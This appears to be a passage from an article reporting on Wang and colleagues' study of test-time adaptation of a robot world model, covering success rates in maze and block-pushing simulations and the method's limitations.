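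Adaptation helped most where the original model was poor. In mazes with layouts absent from the training data, it raised a gradient planner's success rate from 53% to 66%, or to 79% when the researchers updated the predictor's first layers instead of its last. In a block-pushing test with only 1,000 training trajectories, adaptation raised the success rate from 28% to 61%, while a frozen model trained on 16 times as many trajectories reached 44%. In a familiar maze, where the frozen model already succeeded more than 80% of the time, adaptation made almost no difference.

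Adaptation therefore reduced speed only slightly and caused no noticeable loss of capability in these tests. It helped only modestly when the researchers turned either the movable block or the fixed marker red, probably because the model used color to tell the two apart. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that light updates can't supply features the model never learned.

The tests provide little evidence about stronger search. CEM ran for 10 rounds of 200 candidates, and on Wall its success rate began to fall only after round 11. An update also corrects predictions only for the kind of action the robot has just taken, so the next search can exploit a different error. Updates do not correct a flawed cost function either.

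The first action of every episode still comes from the uncorrected model. The trials were all in simulation, and most allowed up to 20 rounds of planning, so the robot usually had time to recover from an early mistake. Wang and colleagues also restore the original weights at the start of each episode. This keeps bad updates from lasting, but it also discards useful ones, so a robot may begin an episode with a mistake it had learned to avoid in the previous one.
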